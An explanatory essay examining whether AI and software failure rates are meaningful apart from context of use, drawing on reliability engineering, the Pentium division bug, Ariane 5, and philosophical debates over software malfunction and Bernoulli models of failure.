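# Whether AI failure rates mean anything apart from the context of use

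## What a failure rate is and why context is in question

An AI model's failure rate is how often it does not do what someone needs it to do, such as one wrong answer in a hundred queries or two botched conversations per day of service. Engineers have estimated such rates for ordinary software since the early 1970s. For language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, most published figures come from standardised tests. People can easily read a test result as a fixed property of the model, like the weight of a car.

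Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, rejects that reading. Zhao observes that two people can use the same highly ranked model, and one gets steady help while the other runs into errors, needless refusals and inconsistent advice. Zhao concludes that any assessment of reliability must specify the users and conditions of use. Some parts of that thesis are much easier to defend than others, and distinguishing them requires a few definitions.

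### How a language model answers a query

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Developers set its internal numbers, the weights, by training it on a great deal of text. The function takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The surrounding software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process until it draws a marker that ends the answer. Many recent models use the same procedure to produce a long stretch of working before the answer.

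Because the system's output is partly random, the same query can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next, with nothing else changed. So even a single input x has a failure probability q(x), the chance that the system fails when given that input.

Users rarely use a model on its own. The operator of the service usually puts a system prompt (standing instructions) before each query. The operator also chooses how much randomness to allow in generating answers, and may add a search over stored documents (retrieval), tools such as a calculator, and filters that block some outputs. Together, the model and these additions and settings make up the *configuration*. Changing any of the additions or settings can change the answers, even if the model's weights stay the same.

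Suppose a company licenses one model and builds two services on it. The first, based on an example of Zhao's, is a billing-support assistant for customers. It reads a restricted summary of the customer's account and the company's policy documents, answers billing questions and recommends handing a case to a human, but it cannot change anything in the account. The second, which is invented here, is a research assistant for the company's lawyers. It searches statutes, judgments and old contracts and drafts answers with citations.

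The weights are the same, but almost everything else differs. Customers send short, misspelt, repetitive messages about late fees and double charges, while lawyers send long questions that seldom repeat and often come with a contract attached. "Sixty days" may be enough for a customer who asks how long they have to dispute a charge, but a lawyer asking about the same deadline also needs the provision that sets it and the exceptions.

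### Benchmarks and graders

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a procedure for marking the outputs. A configuration's benchmark score is the share of items it passes. Some benchmarks, such as the widely used MMLU, consist of multiple-choice questions. Others require the configuration to write a program, which is then run to see whether it works.

The *grader* is the person, rule or other model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. An answer key is enough to grade multiple-choice questions, but grading a support conversation takes judgment, which can be wrong. Human raters disagree with one another, and Zhao notes that language models used as judges have known biases, such as preferring longer answers and their own answers. A more lenient grader can therefore raise a score as much as a better model can.

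A model that scores 97% on a benchmark has a failure rate of three in a hundred on those items, under that grader. The claim that the billing assistant's customers will also see three failures in a hundred queries needs further support. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) class most benchmark results as descriptive statistics, which summarise how a model did on the items in the set but don't estimate how it will do on future inputs.

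### Faults, failures and patterns of use

A *failure* occurs when a system does not deliver what its use requires. A *fault* is a defect in the system that produces a failure only when some input or state triggers it. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, calls a fault dormant until it causes an error inside the system, and adds that many errors never reach the user.

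The best-known everyday case is Intel's Pentium processor, which in 1994 turned out to have a design fault in its division circuitry. Like a software fault, it was part of the design and had no effect on almost all inputs, but it gave a slightly wrong quotient for certain pairs of numbers. Intel estimated that an average user would meet an error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold computers containing the chip, estimated once every 24 days.

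IBM Research (1994) compared Intel's calculation with its own. Intel had assumed that every possible 64-bit pattern was equally likely for both numbers in a division, which gives one error in 9 billion divisions, and that a spreadsheet user performs 1,000 divisions a day. IBM disputed both assumptions. An error can occur only when the denominator has a long run of 1s in its binary form, and such numbers are rare among all possible numbers but fairly common among the results of ordinary arithmetic. For example, dividing by exactly 3.0 is safe, but a computer that displays 4.1 minus 1.1 as 3.0 actually stores a very slightly different number, which has the dangerous pattern. When IBM's researchers added and subtracted small dollar amounts at random, about one result in 300 was a denominator that could cause an error. They estimated one error in 100 million divisions overall, and 4.2 million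 divisions a day for someone who recalculates spreadsheets for 15 minutes.

The choice of numbers thus accounts for a factor of 90 between the two estimates, and the amount of dividing for a factor of 4,200, so the companies disagreed mostly about how much people use division. IBM's figures were rough, and both companies had a stake in the result, since Intel had a chip to defend and IBM had just announced that it would stop selling Pentiums. But the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt studied the bug independently, and in Stanford University's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application* he called the rate "extraordinarily dependent on the application". The rates he gave ranged from one error in 40 billion operations on perfectly random numbers to one in a few thousand for the most vulnerable programs.

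Intel and IBM disagreed about the Pentium's *operational profile*, which is the probability distribution of a system's inputs and conditions in a given use. The Pentium's profile covers which numbers a user divides by which. The billing assistant's profile includes the shares of messages that concern late fees, that are in Spanish and that arrive with a screenshot. Averaging q(x) over the profile gives the failure rate for that use.

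A *failure rate* is the proportion of uses that end in failure, or the number of failures per unit of exposure, and it is incomplete without its unit. IBM estimated that the same chip, with the same user, would fail once in 100 million divisions, or once in 24 days of spreadsheet work. Reliability requirements also use different units. *Evaluation of Software Dependability* (Littlewood, 1996) cites a limit of one failure in a billion hours for the flight-critical electronics of civil aircraft, and one in a thousand demands for the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor.

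A count of faults can't replace a failure rate, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao describes a classic study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the known faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

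### The standard definition of reliability

Lyu's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a handbook on software reliability engineering, defines software reliability as the probability that a program will run without failure "for a specified period of time in a specified environment". The American National Standards Institute adopted this definition in 1991. The time can be measured in hours of running, or in runs or transactions where that suits the system better.

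The definition has included the environment since decades before chatbots were benchmarked, and the Pentium illustrates why. According to a note to the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, which the software vendor Squoring reproduces in a manual, the probability depends on the system's inputs and use as well as its faults, because the inputs determine whether the system encounters those faults.

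AI standards still define reliability relative to the conditions of use. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's risk framework, adopts an international definition of reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and "under given conditions". Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues adapt the 1991 wording to language models, defining reliability as the probability of completing a specified number of future tasks without a failure, under a given operational profile.

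Reliability in this sense differs from the failure rate, but can be calculated from it if tasks fail independently of one another. With a failure probability p per task, the chance of n tasks in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At one failure in a hundred, the chance of a hundred tasks in a row without a failure is only about 37%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues limit their method to tasks that each start in a fresh session, because a mistake early in a long conversation can cause later ones, and the formula then no longer holds.

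By this definition, a failure rate quoted without an environment is incomplete, like a speed without a unit, but that does not make it false. People can sometimes infer the environment from common knowledge, as they usually can for a calculator. They have much less to go on when a model serves both a billing desk and a legal department.

### Reliability, safety and security

Reliability is only part of what people want to know when they ask whether they can trust a system. Safety is the absence of unacceptable harm. Security is protection against people who mean to misuse or damage the system, and Avizienis and colleagues divide it into confidentiality, integrity and availability to authorized users.

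Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* gives an example of a system that is reliable but unsafe, a chemical plant that makes its product without fail while releasing toxic material into the surroundings. The plant's mission is to make chemicals, and not poisoning the neighbours is a constraint on how it may do so. A count of production failures would not include a breach of that constraint. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that a system can also be unreliable but safe, if it fails often but always into a harmless state.

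Context affects safety and reliability differently. In a column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing the same gun in a crowded mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places, but firing it is safe only in the desert. A change of surroundings doesn't always alter reliability, but it does when it changes the inputs or conditions the system has to handle, or what people require of it.

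In the billing service, the three properties overlap but are distinct. If the assistant shows one customer another's account details, that is a failure under any sensible specification, and Zhao lists it among the severe ones. If an outsider tricked the assistant into doing it, it is also a security breach, and a profile of ordinary customers' messages is poor evidence of how often that will happen. A clumsy reply to a question about a late fee endangers nobody, but it counts against reliability if the company requires better.

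### Three questions that get run together

To ask whether failure rates mean anything apart from context is to ask at least three things, and the answers can differ.

One question is whether *failure* depends on context, so that an output can't count as a failure until someone has settled what it is for. A wrong quotient from a divider looks like a failure regardless of who asked for it, but "sixty days", as an answer about disputed charges, looks adequate in one of the company's services and deficient in the other.

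Another question is whether the *rate* depends on context, even when everyone agrees which outputs are failures. Nobody in 1994 disputed that the Pentium's bad quotients were wrong, yet the two companies' estimates of the failure rate differed by a factor of about 400,000. The case proves that a rate can depend on use, but not that every rate does so enough to matter. A program that failed equally often on every kind of input would have the same rate per input for all its users, and how close language models come to that has to be measured.

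The last question is whether a *benchmark* can supply the rate. Even if rates depend on use, a test set can still give a good one. If the company picks two thousand past billing conversations at random, replays them and grades the replies by what its customers need, the resulting benchmark is directly relevant to the billing service as long as customers keep asking similar things. It would be of very little use for judging the lawyers' assistant. Zhao accepts that benchmark results can contribute to a reliability assessment when the sampling matches the intended use, or when a justified argument connects the two.

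People arguing about AI reliability often confuse these questions. Evidence that a model's error rate varies from user to user shows only that a reported rate must specify which users it covers, but people sometimes cite it as proof that no such rate means anything.

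## Whether software can fail apart from a use

Someone who thinks that software fails only relative to a context can set the argument out in six steps.

1. A failure is an event in which a system does not deliver what somebody requires of it.
2. Nobody requires anything of a program until they want it for something.
3. So an output is a failure only relative to some use.
4. A fault in a program does nothing until an input or state triggers it.
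5. The use determines which inputs and states the program meets.
6. So whether a program fails, and how often, depends on its use.

Steps 1 to 3 are about requirements and steps 4 to 6 are about causes, and either half can hold without the other. All Pentium owners required a correct quotient, and only their exposure to the fault differed. The opposite case would be a program that printed "sixty days" in reply to every question about disputed charges. Its output would never vary with the input, but the billing desk and the legal department could still judge it differently.

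### Specification, function and expectation

If a failure is a shortfall, the output must fall short of some standard. Engineers have used a written specification, the system's intended function and the expectations of its users as the standard.

Avizienis and colleagues define a system's function as what people intend it to do, its functional specification as a description of that function, and its service as the behaviour its users perceive. On their definition, a service can fail either because it departs from the specification or because the specification didn't describe the function adequately. A system can therefore meet its specification and still fail. Suppose the billing assistant's specification requires it to quote the dispute deadline from the policy on file, and the company changes the deadline without updating the file. The assistant then complies with its specification but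 gives customers the wrong date.

Appealing to a program's function raises the question of whose intentions determine it. In *An intentionalist understanding of software functions*, a 2026 paper listed on PhilPeople, Jeroen de Haas defends the view that a program's function is the effect on its surroundings that its designer intended. That works well for a program with one designer and one job. But a company may turn a general-purpose language model into a billing assistant that handles late fees, a task the model's developer may never have considered. Such a model gets a definite function only when someone configures it for one.

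Chillarege (1996), in *What Is Software Failure?*, proposes that software fails when it does not meet the customer's expectation, or when the customer cannot do useful work with it. Laprie had earlier defined failure as a departure from the specification. Chillarege thinks that definition suits hardware, because hardware makers write reasonably full specifications, and replaces it for software because most software products have no well-defined specification and their customers don't expect one.

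Chillarege reports that about 90% of the problems customers bring to service centres need no change to the program, because they are difficulties with installing it, using it, configuring it or making it work with other products. The traditional definition of failure left these problems out, so counting all of them under the new one would multiply the number of failures by ten with no change to the program. Chillarege doesn't say which products the figure comes from, so the factor of ten is only a rough indication. Chillarege also accepts that the standard will move as customers learn more and products change. A failure rate could then rise from one year to the next because users had become more demanding.

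Taken literally, the expectation standard counts too much as failure. Someone who asks the billing assistant for a neighbour's account details may well expect to get them, but the assistant does not fail by refusing. The standard could be limited to justified expectations, but which expectations are justified depends on what kind of service the company said it was offering and what comparable services do, so the standard would still depend on the assistant's function. The specification has limits too, since a project's maintainers can reject code that passes every written test.

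Under each of the three standards, an output is a failure only relative to something outside it, so step 2 of the argument stands. But the standards need different amounts of context. An inspector can judge an output against a specification or an intended function without knowing who the user is, because both belong to the product. Only the expectation standard makes failure depend on the particular user. The requirements half of the argument therefore shows that failure is relative to a purpose. Zhao's stronger thesis, that reliability is specific to users, needs the further claim that different people use the same product for different purposes.

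### The dispute over whether software can malfunction

Some philosophers have denied that software can malfunction in the way other artefacts do. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, first distinguish two ways in which ordinary objects go wrong. An object *dysfunctions* when it performs its function less reliably or effectively than one justifiably expects for its type. A starter motor with a few missing teeth dysfunctions because it more often fails to start the car than normal motors of its type do. An object *misfunctions* when it can still do its job but also produces a harmful side effect that it need not have, as with a camera that takes good pictures but overheats and may burn the photographer.

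Both definitions compare an object with others of its type. A cheap dart gun that often misses does not dysfunction if it hits as often as other guns of the same make. Copies of a program all contain the same instructions, so no copy can do worse than the rest unless its hardware is faulty. Floridi and colleagues conclude that a copy of a program cannot dysfunction. It cannot misfunction either, because every other copy has the same side effects. In 2008, a patch for the online game *EVE Online* used a file name, boot.ini, that the operating system needed to start up, and several thousand computers would no longer start. Every copy of the patch had the same flaw, so on this account no copy misfunctioned and the error lay in the design.

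They allow one exception, for comparisons between products. Suppose Microsoft Word restarted whenever a user typed in a left-to-right language, switched to a right-to-left one and indented the text, and a rival word processor did not. Word as a product would then misfunction, but only in a loose sense, because the cause would again be a design error.

This undermines failure rates less than it seems to. "Malfunction" in this vocabulary compares an item with its type, whereas a failure in the engineers' sense means that somebody doesn't get what they required. The owners of the computers that wouldn't start did not get what they required, whether or not we say the patch malfunctioned. Floridi and colleagues themselves accept that a *design* can be unreliable if it does not completely satisfy the intended specification. A failure rate for a language model describes the design, since hardly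 anyone wants to know whether one copy of the weights is worse than another.

Floridi and colleagues give another example that is harder to accept, in which a programmer means to write code that multiplies two whole numbers but mistakenly writes code that adds them. They hold that, strictly, we should judge the program as an adder, and it adds perfectly. But if the code alone determines a program's function, no program can compute wrongly, because whatever it does counts as its function. The blog Entropic Thoughts takes nearly this view of the Therac-25, a radiation-treatment machine whose software was involved in three deaths and three injuries from overdoses between 1985 and 1987. An operator who typed fast could switch on a high-power beam, and because this was reproducible, the blog classes it as an emergent functionality of the design. That is a fair account of the mechanism, but an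 account of the machine's function should also include what people wanted the machine to do.

In *Mechanistic miscomputation*, Dewhurst defends the narrower claim that a mechanism working correctly in the physical sense cannot miscompute because of a programmer's error. The paper replies to *Miscomputation*, in which Fresco and Primiero (2013) classified the ways a computation can go wrong and treated malfunction as only one of them. One can accept Dewhurst's claim and still hold that the user got a wrong answer, since the claim concerns only where to locate the mistake.

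De Haas and Houkes (2025) give the most direct reply in *Can't Software Malfunction?* They argue that blaming every fault on the design wrongly assumes that software is a self-contained unit and that it gives the engineer complete control over what the machine does. Software has become too complex for any technique to locate every fault reliably, and many people and processes now come between writing a program and running it. So a program's performance can vary, often for the worse, without any hardware failure or design error. They say that questions about what failed, why, and who could have foreseen it generally have no single clear answer.

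The billing assistant fits this description. Its weights, system prompt, stored documents and filters may come from four different teams, and a wrong deadline might result from an old document combined with an instruction to trust the documents. The idea that software always satisfies its design applies even less to the weights, because developers obtain them by training and nobody wrote down the steps that lead from a customer's question to an answer.

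### How a context triggers a fault

The part of the argument about causes is stated most clearly in work on safety-critical control systems. Garrett and Apostolakis (1999), in *Context in the Risk Assessment of Digital Systems*, joined a debate about whether risk analysts can model software failures with probabilities. They hold that software does not behave probabilistically, because it does the same thing whenever its input and internal state are the same. The uncertainty comes from its surroundings, because nobody knows in advance everything a program will encounter. A failure happens when the program encounters a set of conditions for which its designers did not properly prepare it, which Garrett and Apostolakis call an *error-forcing context*.

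The code that adds when it should multiply gives the right answer for 2 and 2 and for 0 and 0, but a wrong answer for every other pair of whole numbers. The fault is always in the code, but a user who only ever multiplies 2 by 2 will never see a failure. If someone enters 2 and 3, the program will return 5 instead of 6 every time.

In a real control system, the context is usually a combination of conditions, such as a sensor reading, an operating mode and an earlier command. To find these combinations, Garrett and Apostolakis use fault trees, diagrams that start from an unwanted event and branch backwards into the conditions that could cause it. They look for the *prime implicants*, the combinations that are enough to cause the event but would not be if any condition were removed. In *Incorporating software failure in risk analysis*, Thieme, Mosleh and colleagues write that this requires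 an analyst to represent every hazardous state of the system, model how the software moves the system between states, and trace a given failure back to the states before it.

Language models don't quite fit this account. Thieme and colleagues take software to be deterministic, so that a failure always recurs under the same circumstances. That isn't true of a model that draws its tokens at random, unless the draws count among the circumstances, and users neither see nor choose the draws. From a user's point of view, a context raises the chance of failure without guaranteeing it. To use invented numbers, q(x) might go from 0.01 to 0.3 if a contract contains two conflicting deadlines. Step 4 of the argument then needs a small change, because an input makes a failure more or less likely instead of triggering it outright. Step 6 still follows, since the use determines how often the model receives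 inputs that make failure more likely.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a new European rocket, veered off its path and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The software responsible had worked on the previous model, Ariane 4. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's report, describes the chain of events in unusual detail.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, a unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement and sends the measurements to the main computer. One of its routines aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4, the engineers let this routine run for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that, if a countdown stopped in its last seconds, the launch team could restart it without realigning the unit, which takes 45 minutes or more. The team used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently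 and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it for commonality. The Board presumes that people thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

The routine calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The engineers had identified seven variables at risk of exceeding that kind of limit. They protected four and left three unprotected to save computing time, reasoning that physical limits or large safety margins would keep those three within range. Ariane 4's trajectory did keep this number within range, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the number became too large, the conversion produced an error, and the back-up unit shut down. The active unit, which ran identical software, shut down for the same reason a twentieth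 of a second later. The main computer then treated the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

Whether the code failed depends on the standard one applies. The unit mostly met its specification, which required the processor to stop after any detected error. The project's partners had jointly agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of that specification, and the supplier, in the Board's words, "was only following the specification". But the unit failed completely at its function, which was to give the main computer the rocket's orientation. The Board blames "specification and design errors in the software" for the loss, while remarking that software "does not fail in the same sense as a mechanical system". The function seems the better standard here, because a standard by which nothing went wrong until the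 rocket broke up would not be much use to the people building the next one.

The case also illustrates an error-forcing context. The unprotected conversion caused an error only because two conditions held at once: the alignment routine was still running, and the horizontal velocity was high. Losing the rocket required two more conditions, a rule that any error must stop the processor and a back-up running the same software.

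It's even debatable whether the code had a fault while it flew on Ariane 4. A fault can be defined as a defect that some input can turn into a failure, but no Ariane 4 flight could supply that input. One may say that the fault was dormant, or that the code became faulty when engineers moved it to another rocket. Either way, its record on Ariane 4 was little evidence of how it would do on Ariane 5. The Board saw a "definite risk" in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit. The supplier could have tested it on the ground with simulated signals for the new trajectory, and the Board concluded that such a test would have exposed the problem.

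### Software that meets its requirements and still contributes to an accident

Leveson, who gave the example of the reliable but unsafe chemical plant, argues that accidents involving software, like this one, usually come from flawed requirements. The people who wrote the requirements made a wrong assumption about the system the software controls or overlooked a condition it would encounter. Making the program follow those requirements more exactly does nothing to prevent the accident.

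A standard way of reasoning about specifications makes the point precise. Let R be what people need to be true in the world, such as that the rocket stays on course. Let S be the specification of the software and A the assumptions about its surroundings. The designers have to show that

A and S together imply R.

A program that satisfies the specification S guarantees the requirement R only as long as the assumptions A are true. On Ariane 5, A included the assumption that the horizontal value would stay small. Nobody checked this assumption against the rocket's new trajectory, for which it was false.

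The Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999, probably crashed in the same way. According to the accepted explanation, as described in EEJournal (2009), a sensor registered the vibration of a deploying leg as contact with the ground, and the software shut the engines down too early. If so, the article adds, every element of the software worked to its specification and nothing failed. O'Reilly's *12.2 Safety requirements*, a section of the textbook *Software Engineering*, describes an accident at Warsaw Airport in which an Airbus's braking software operated as specified, but the specification did not cover the rare situation that arose.

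"Nothing failed" is true of the lander only if failing means departing from the specification. On the wider definition of Avizienis and colleagues, the landing software failed because its specification was inadequate. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "fail" means. The rest is about what engineers should check, and there Leveson's argument is persuasive, because testing a program against S cannot reveal that A is false. The accidents show that this can happen, but they don't establish her claim that it is the usual cause, because three well-known cases can't show how common it is.

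### Hard cases

A calculator that returns 5 for 2 + 2 looks like a failure in any context. One could invent exceptions, such as a toy that gives wrong answers for children to catch, but nobody would sell that toy as a calculator. Floridi and colleagues make the related point that a telephone that holds a door badly is not a defective doorstop, because holding doors was never its function. The requirement to return 4 comes from the kind of device a calculator is, so one can apply it without knowing anything about the user. If the calculator returns 5 for *every* sum, even the frequency of failure hardly depends on use, since almost any pattern of sums will give a rate close to 100%. Context does matter when the question is how precise an answer must be. An answer of 0.33 for one divided by three is good enough for splitting a restaurant bill but not for surveying a border.

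A crash is usually an equally clear failure, but a service can also stop on purpose. Avizienis and colleagues distinguish an outage, which a failure causes, from a shutdown, in which someone with authority halts the service. A customer who gets no reply from the billing assistant at midnight can't tell which has happened. Avizienis and colleagues also allow for degraded modes, such as slow or limited service, that a specification may provide for. An assistant that stops answering questions about balances when the account database is down, but still answers general questions, has partly failed, though it has also done what a careful designer would want.

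Whether a false citation is a failure depends much more on the use. Suppose the legal research assistant supports a point with a judgment that no court ever gave. This is plainly a failure for a lawyer preparing a brief, because a citation is meant to direct the reader to a real source. But if a novelist who needs a courtroom scene gets the same invented judgment, it is suitable, and a real case with real parties might be less so.

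The novelist in this example presumably mentioned the novel, so the two requests were different, and anyone who reads the whole exchange can tell which output was a failure. Often the input does contain the context, particularly when a long system prompt describes the service, and one can then judge each pair of input and output without knowing anything else. But people leave a great deal out of their requests. A novelist and a lawyer could both type "give me a case where a supplier was liable for late delivery" into the same general-purpose chatbot and receive the same reply, which would let down only one of them. The chance of failure on an input, q(x), therefore has no definite value until someone has fixed the requirement as well as the input. Two graders with different requirements can assign different values of q(x) to the same configuration, and both can be right.

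The company and the customer can have conflicting requirements when an assistant refuses a request. When the billing assistant declines to reverse a charge, the company is satisfied because the assistant has no authority to change accounts, but the customer, who wanted the money back, is not. If the company counts only unauthorised promises as failures, it will record a success, while a customer survey may record a failure. Neither count is mistaken, but readers can't tell which one a failure rate reflects unless they know whose requirement it uses. Some refusals fail both parties, such as refusing to explain what a late fee is.

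An overlong answer is close to what Floridi and colleagues call a misfunction. If an assistant gives the right deadline but surrounds it with six paragraphs on the history of the policy, it still performs its function, but the length is a side effect that gives people a reason not to use the service. Their test is whether the bad effect is avoidable. They don't count pollution from fuel-burning cars as a misfunction as long as no comparable car can avoid it, but a squealing car does misfunction, because other cars don't squeal. The six paragraphs are avoidable too, since plenty of services can state a deadline in a sentence. Floridi and colleagues also observe that a starter motor either starts the car or doesn't, while a windscreen wiper can clean the glass more or less well. Answer length also varies by degree, so before anyone can count overlong answers, somebody has to decide how long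 is too long, and that may depend on whether the reader is a customer on a phone or a lawyer who wants the history.

### Requirements that nearly everyone shares

The calculator example suggests an objection to the whole argument. Some requirements may be so common that, in practice, failing to meet them counts as failure in any context. Sums should be right, programs should not crash, and an assistant should not present an invented source as real or give away a customer's account details. Since practically every use includes these requirements, it would be pedantic to insist that each is relative to a use.

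The objection is correct for the purpose of counting failures. When nearly all users agree on a requirement, a tester can mark outputs without asking who they are for. A test of arithmetic, for example, can use one answer key for everyone. A requirement can be relative in principle to some purpose and still be the same for every purpose anyone has. It therefore does not follow from step 3 that no failure can be identified outside a particular deployment.

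The objection doesn't address the half about causes, though. People can agree about which sums are wrong without knowing how often a given user will meet them. They can also agree that something is a failure without knowing how much it matters. Thieme and colleagues count every output that differs from the expected one as a failure and then use the context to work out which failures have bad consequences. An invented court judgment that a lawyer catches in a first draft wastes a few minutes, but the same judgment in a filed brief could do much more harm.

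Shared requirements also cover only some kinds of failure. They work well for identifying false statements and crashes, but they help little in judging whether an answer was complete, short enough or suited to its reader, or whether a refusal was justified. Much of what the billing assistant and the legal assistant do falls into the second group. For language models in general, the proportion is an empirical question, and it will vary with the service.

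A requirement can seem universal only because nobody has yet found an exception. In the Ariane programme, it was accepted practice for a unit to stop when it detected an error. This made sense for random hardware failures, where a healthy back-up could take over, but not for a design error that both units shared. After the accident, the Board recommended that no sensor should ever stop sending its best available data.

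## Whether a program can have a failure probability

If an ordinary program behaves deterministically, as Garrett and Apostolakis held, the only uncertainty is which error-forcing contexts it will encounter. Engineers have debated since at least the 1990s whether this uncertainty can give a program a failure probability. Language models add a different kind of randomness because they generate their answers by random sampling.

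### The case against a software failure rate

Singpurwalla (1995) argued in *The failure rate of software* that talking about the failure rate of a piece of software generally makes no mathematical sense. Where it does make sense, Singpurwalla added, the rate is personal and exists only in the software engineer's mind.

The mathematical complaint is about the models that engineers use. Singpurwalla calls for models with point masses, which assign a positive probability to a single exact value. For example, a small program may have a real chance of containing no faults. A model with a constant failure rate above zero cannot represent that chance, because it implies that the program will eventually fail.

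If probability is a degree of belief, a program's failure rate is personal. Two engineers who know different things about the program can give it different rates without either being mistaken. Each engineer's rate may also change over time as they learn more.

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object on more practical grounds. Mechanical parts corrode, fatigue and vary in manufacture, but software does not. Many reliability models nevertheless treat the running of a program as a *Bernoulli process*, a series of trials, like coin tosses, that each end in success or failure. The probability of success is the same in every trial, whatever happened before. Daniels and Tudor accept that each run of a program either succeeds or fails, but they deny that the probability usually stays the same. They think that assuming it does makes people far too confident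 in software that has run for a long time without failing.

### Where the randomness comes from

Ladkin and Littlewood, whom Daniels and Tudor quote, agree that software is deterministic, but they reply that nobody knows when a program will next receive an input that makes it fail.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, assign each possible input a fixed value, 1 if the program's output for it is correct and 0 if it is not. But inputs arrive with certain relative frequencies, and the program's probability of failure on demand is the probability that an input drawn with those frequencies has the value 0.

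Ladkin explains the idea with an urn in the book chapter *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*. For each past run of the program, someone puts a ball in the urn with the input written on it, white if the run succeeded and black if it failed. An input that occurred a thousand times is on a thousand balls, all the same colour because the program is deterministic. Repeatedly drawing a ball without looking, putting it back and stirring the urn is a Bernoulli process. The probability of drawing black is the share of black balls, although no ball's colour is random.

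If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the first failure comes on trial number k is

(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ p,

and the average wait is 1/p trials. With p at one in a thousand, the average wait is a thousand trials. The process has no memory, so after a thousand trials without a failure the average wait is still another thousand.

This mathematics applies only under strict conditions, which Ladkin and Littlewood set out:

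- Each trial has a defined starting state and ends in success or failure.
- Nothing left over from earlier trials affects the result.
- The probability of failure stays constant.
- Whoever keeps the record detects every failure and raises no false alarms.
- Inputs in the future use have the same distribution as inputs in the record.
- Nothing unrecorded in the surroundings affects the result.

A device that shuts down a nuclear reactor can meet these conditions. In a simplified version that Ladkin describes elsewhere, the device waits for a signal to stay high for a set time, issues a shutdown command, and then resets all its memory to zero, so each demand starts from the same state. Some programs that use memory also qualify. A temperature controller has to store recent readings to detect that a vessel is heating too fast, but one can treat the whole sequence of readings as a single input.

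An operating system's use is much harder to divide into trials. Ladkin and Littlewood consider a client who has logged about a hundred million hours without a failure and wants to use the system in a critical application. The only plausible trial is a complete run from start-up to shut-down, and its input is everything the system received in between, including the timing. That sequence almost never repeats. The client therefore can't show that the new application will supply the same distribution of inputs, and so can't use the hundred million hours to calculate the probability of failure there.

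Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distributions be identical, not just similar. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches the software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its critical job. That combination never appears in the records. If it turns up occasionally in a new application, the software will fail occasionally, even though the inputs are otherwise the same. How much this matters depends on the failure rate being claimed. For a program that starts afresh each time, a change to one input in a thousand can add at most one failure in a thousand. An increase that large would invalidate a claim of one failure in a hundred thousand but hardly affect a claim of one in fifty.

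### Ladkin's reply to the examples

Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, answers Daniels and Tudor example by example. In general, Ladkin objects that they never define a trial and that their examples break the conditions that anyone using the method has to check.

Daniels and Tudor's simplest example is a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs. The program succeeds 65,535 times, then fails because the counter has reached its limit and wraps round to zero. Someone who had watched all those successes would be most confident just before the failure. Ladkin agrees that these runs are not a Bernoulli process, because the last run's result depends on the earlier runs having raised the counter. Resetting the memory before each run, as developers of safety-critical software commonly do, fixes this only if operators also reset the program in service.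 If they don't, the program could fail in service from a fault that testers who reset it every time would never discover.

Another program in Daniels and Tudor's paper mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours before failing on the next leap day. Ladkin replies that the date is an input to this program, and the record contains no future dates. No statistical model justifies confidence about inputs that nobody has observed. Engineers usually deal with dates by separating the part of the program that depends on them and analysing its code directly. Ladkin also objects to counting hours, since a Bernoulli process counts trials. For continuous running, engineers use its continuous-time counterpart, the Poisson process.

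Daniels and Tudor conclude from the leap-year program that people can't easily identify everything in the environment that software depends on. Ladkin concedes that this is a practical problem and gives another example. When experimenters jammed GPS signals in the North Sea and took a ship through the area, its radar stopped working. The radar's manufacturer said that it did not use GPS, but one small component turned out to use GPS timing signals. Ladkin responds that developers of safety-critical systems must know exactly what their inputs are. This is reasonable advice, but it doesn't help anyone assessing a system whose developers didn't follow it.

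Daniels and Tudor also cite an analysis of a numerical library in which typically 80% of the components had no known defect, so that finding one defect in a component makes more defects there likely. Ladkin sees no connection with Bernoulli processes, and as stated there is little, because the location of faults in the code does not determine how often inputs trigger them. Clusters of failing inputs would be a more serious problem. Bishop's *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles* offers experimental and theoretical evidence that failing inputs form contiguous regions. If a system's inputs change gradually, as temperatures do, the system may stay outside such a region for a long time and then fail repeatedly once it enters, in which case successive demands are not independent.

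Hidden features raise a similar question. Microsoft Excel 97 contained a flight simulator, which users could start with an odd sequence of keystrokes. A user who typed the sequence by accident would find the spreadsheet no longer working as expected. Ladkin answers that if such sequences occur at random in ordinary use, the failures they cause count like any others. If they do not occur at random, they are hard to model. Daniels and Tudor also describe a more worrying case, in which an attacker plants the trigger and may choose when it goes off.

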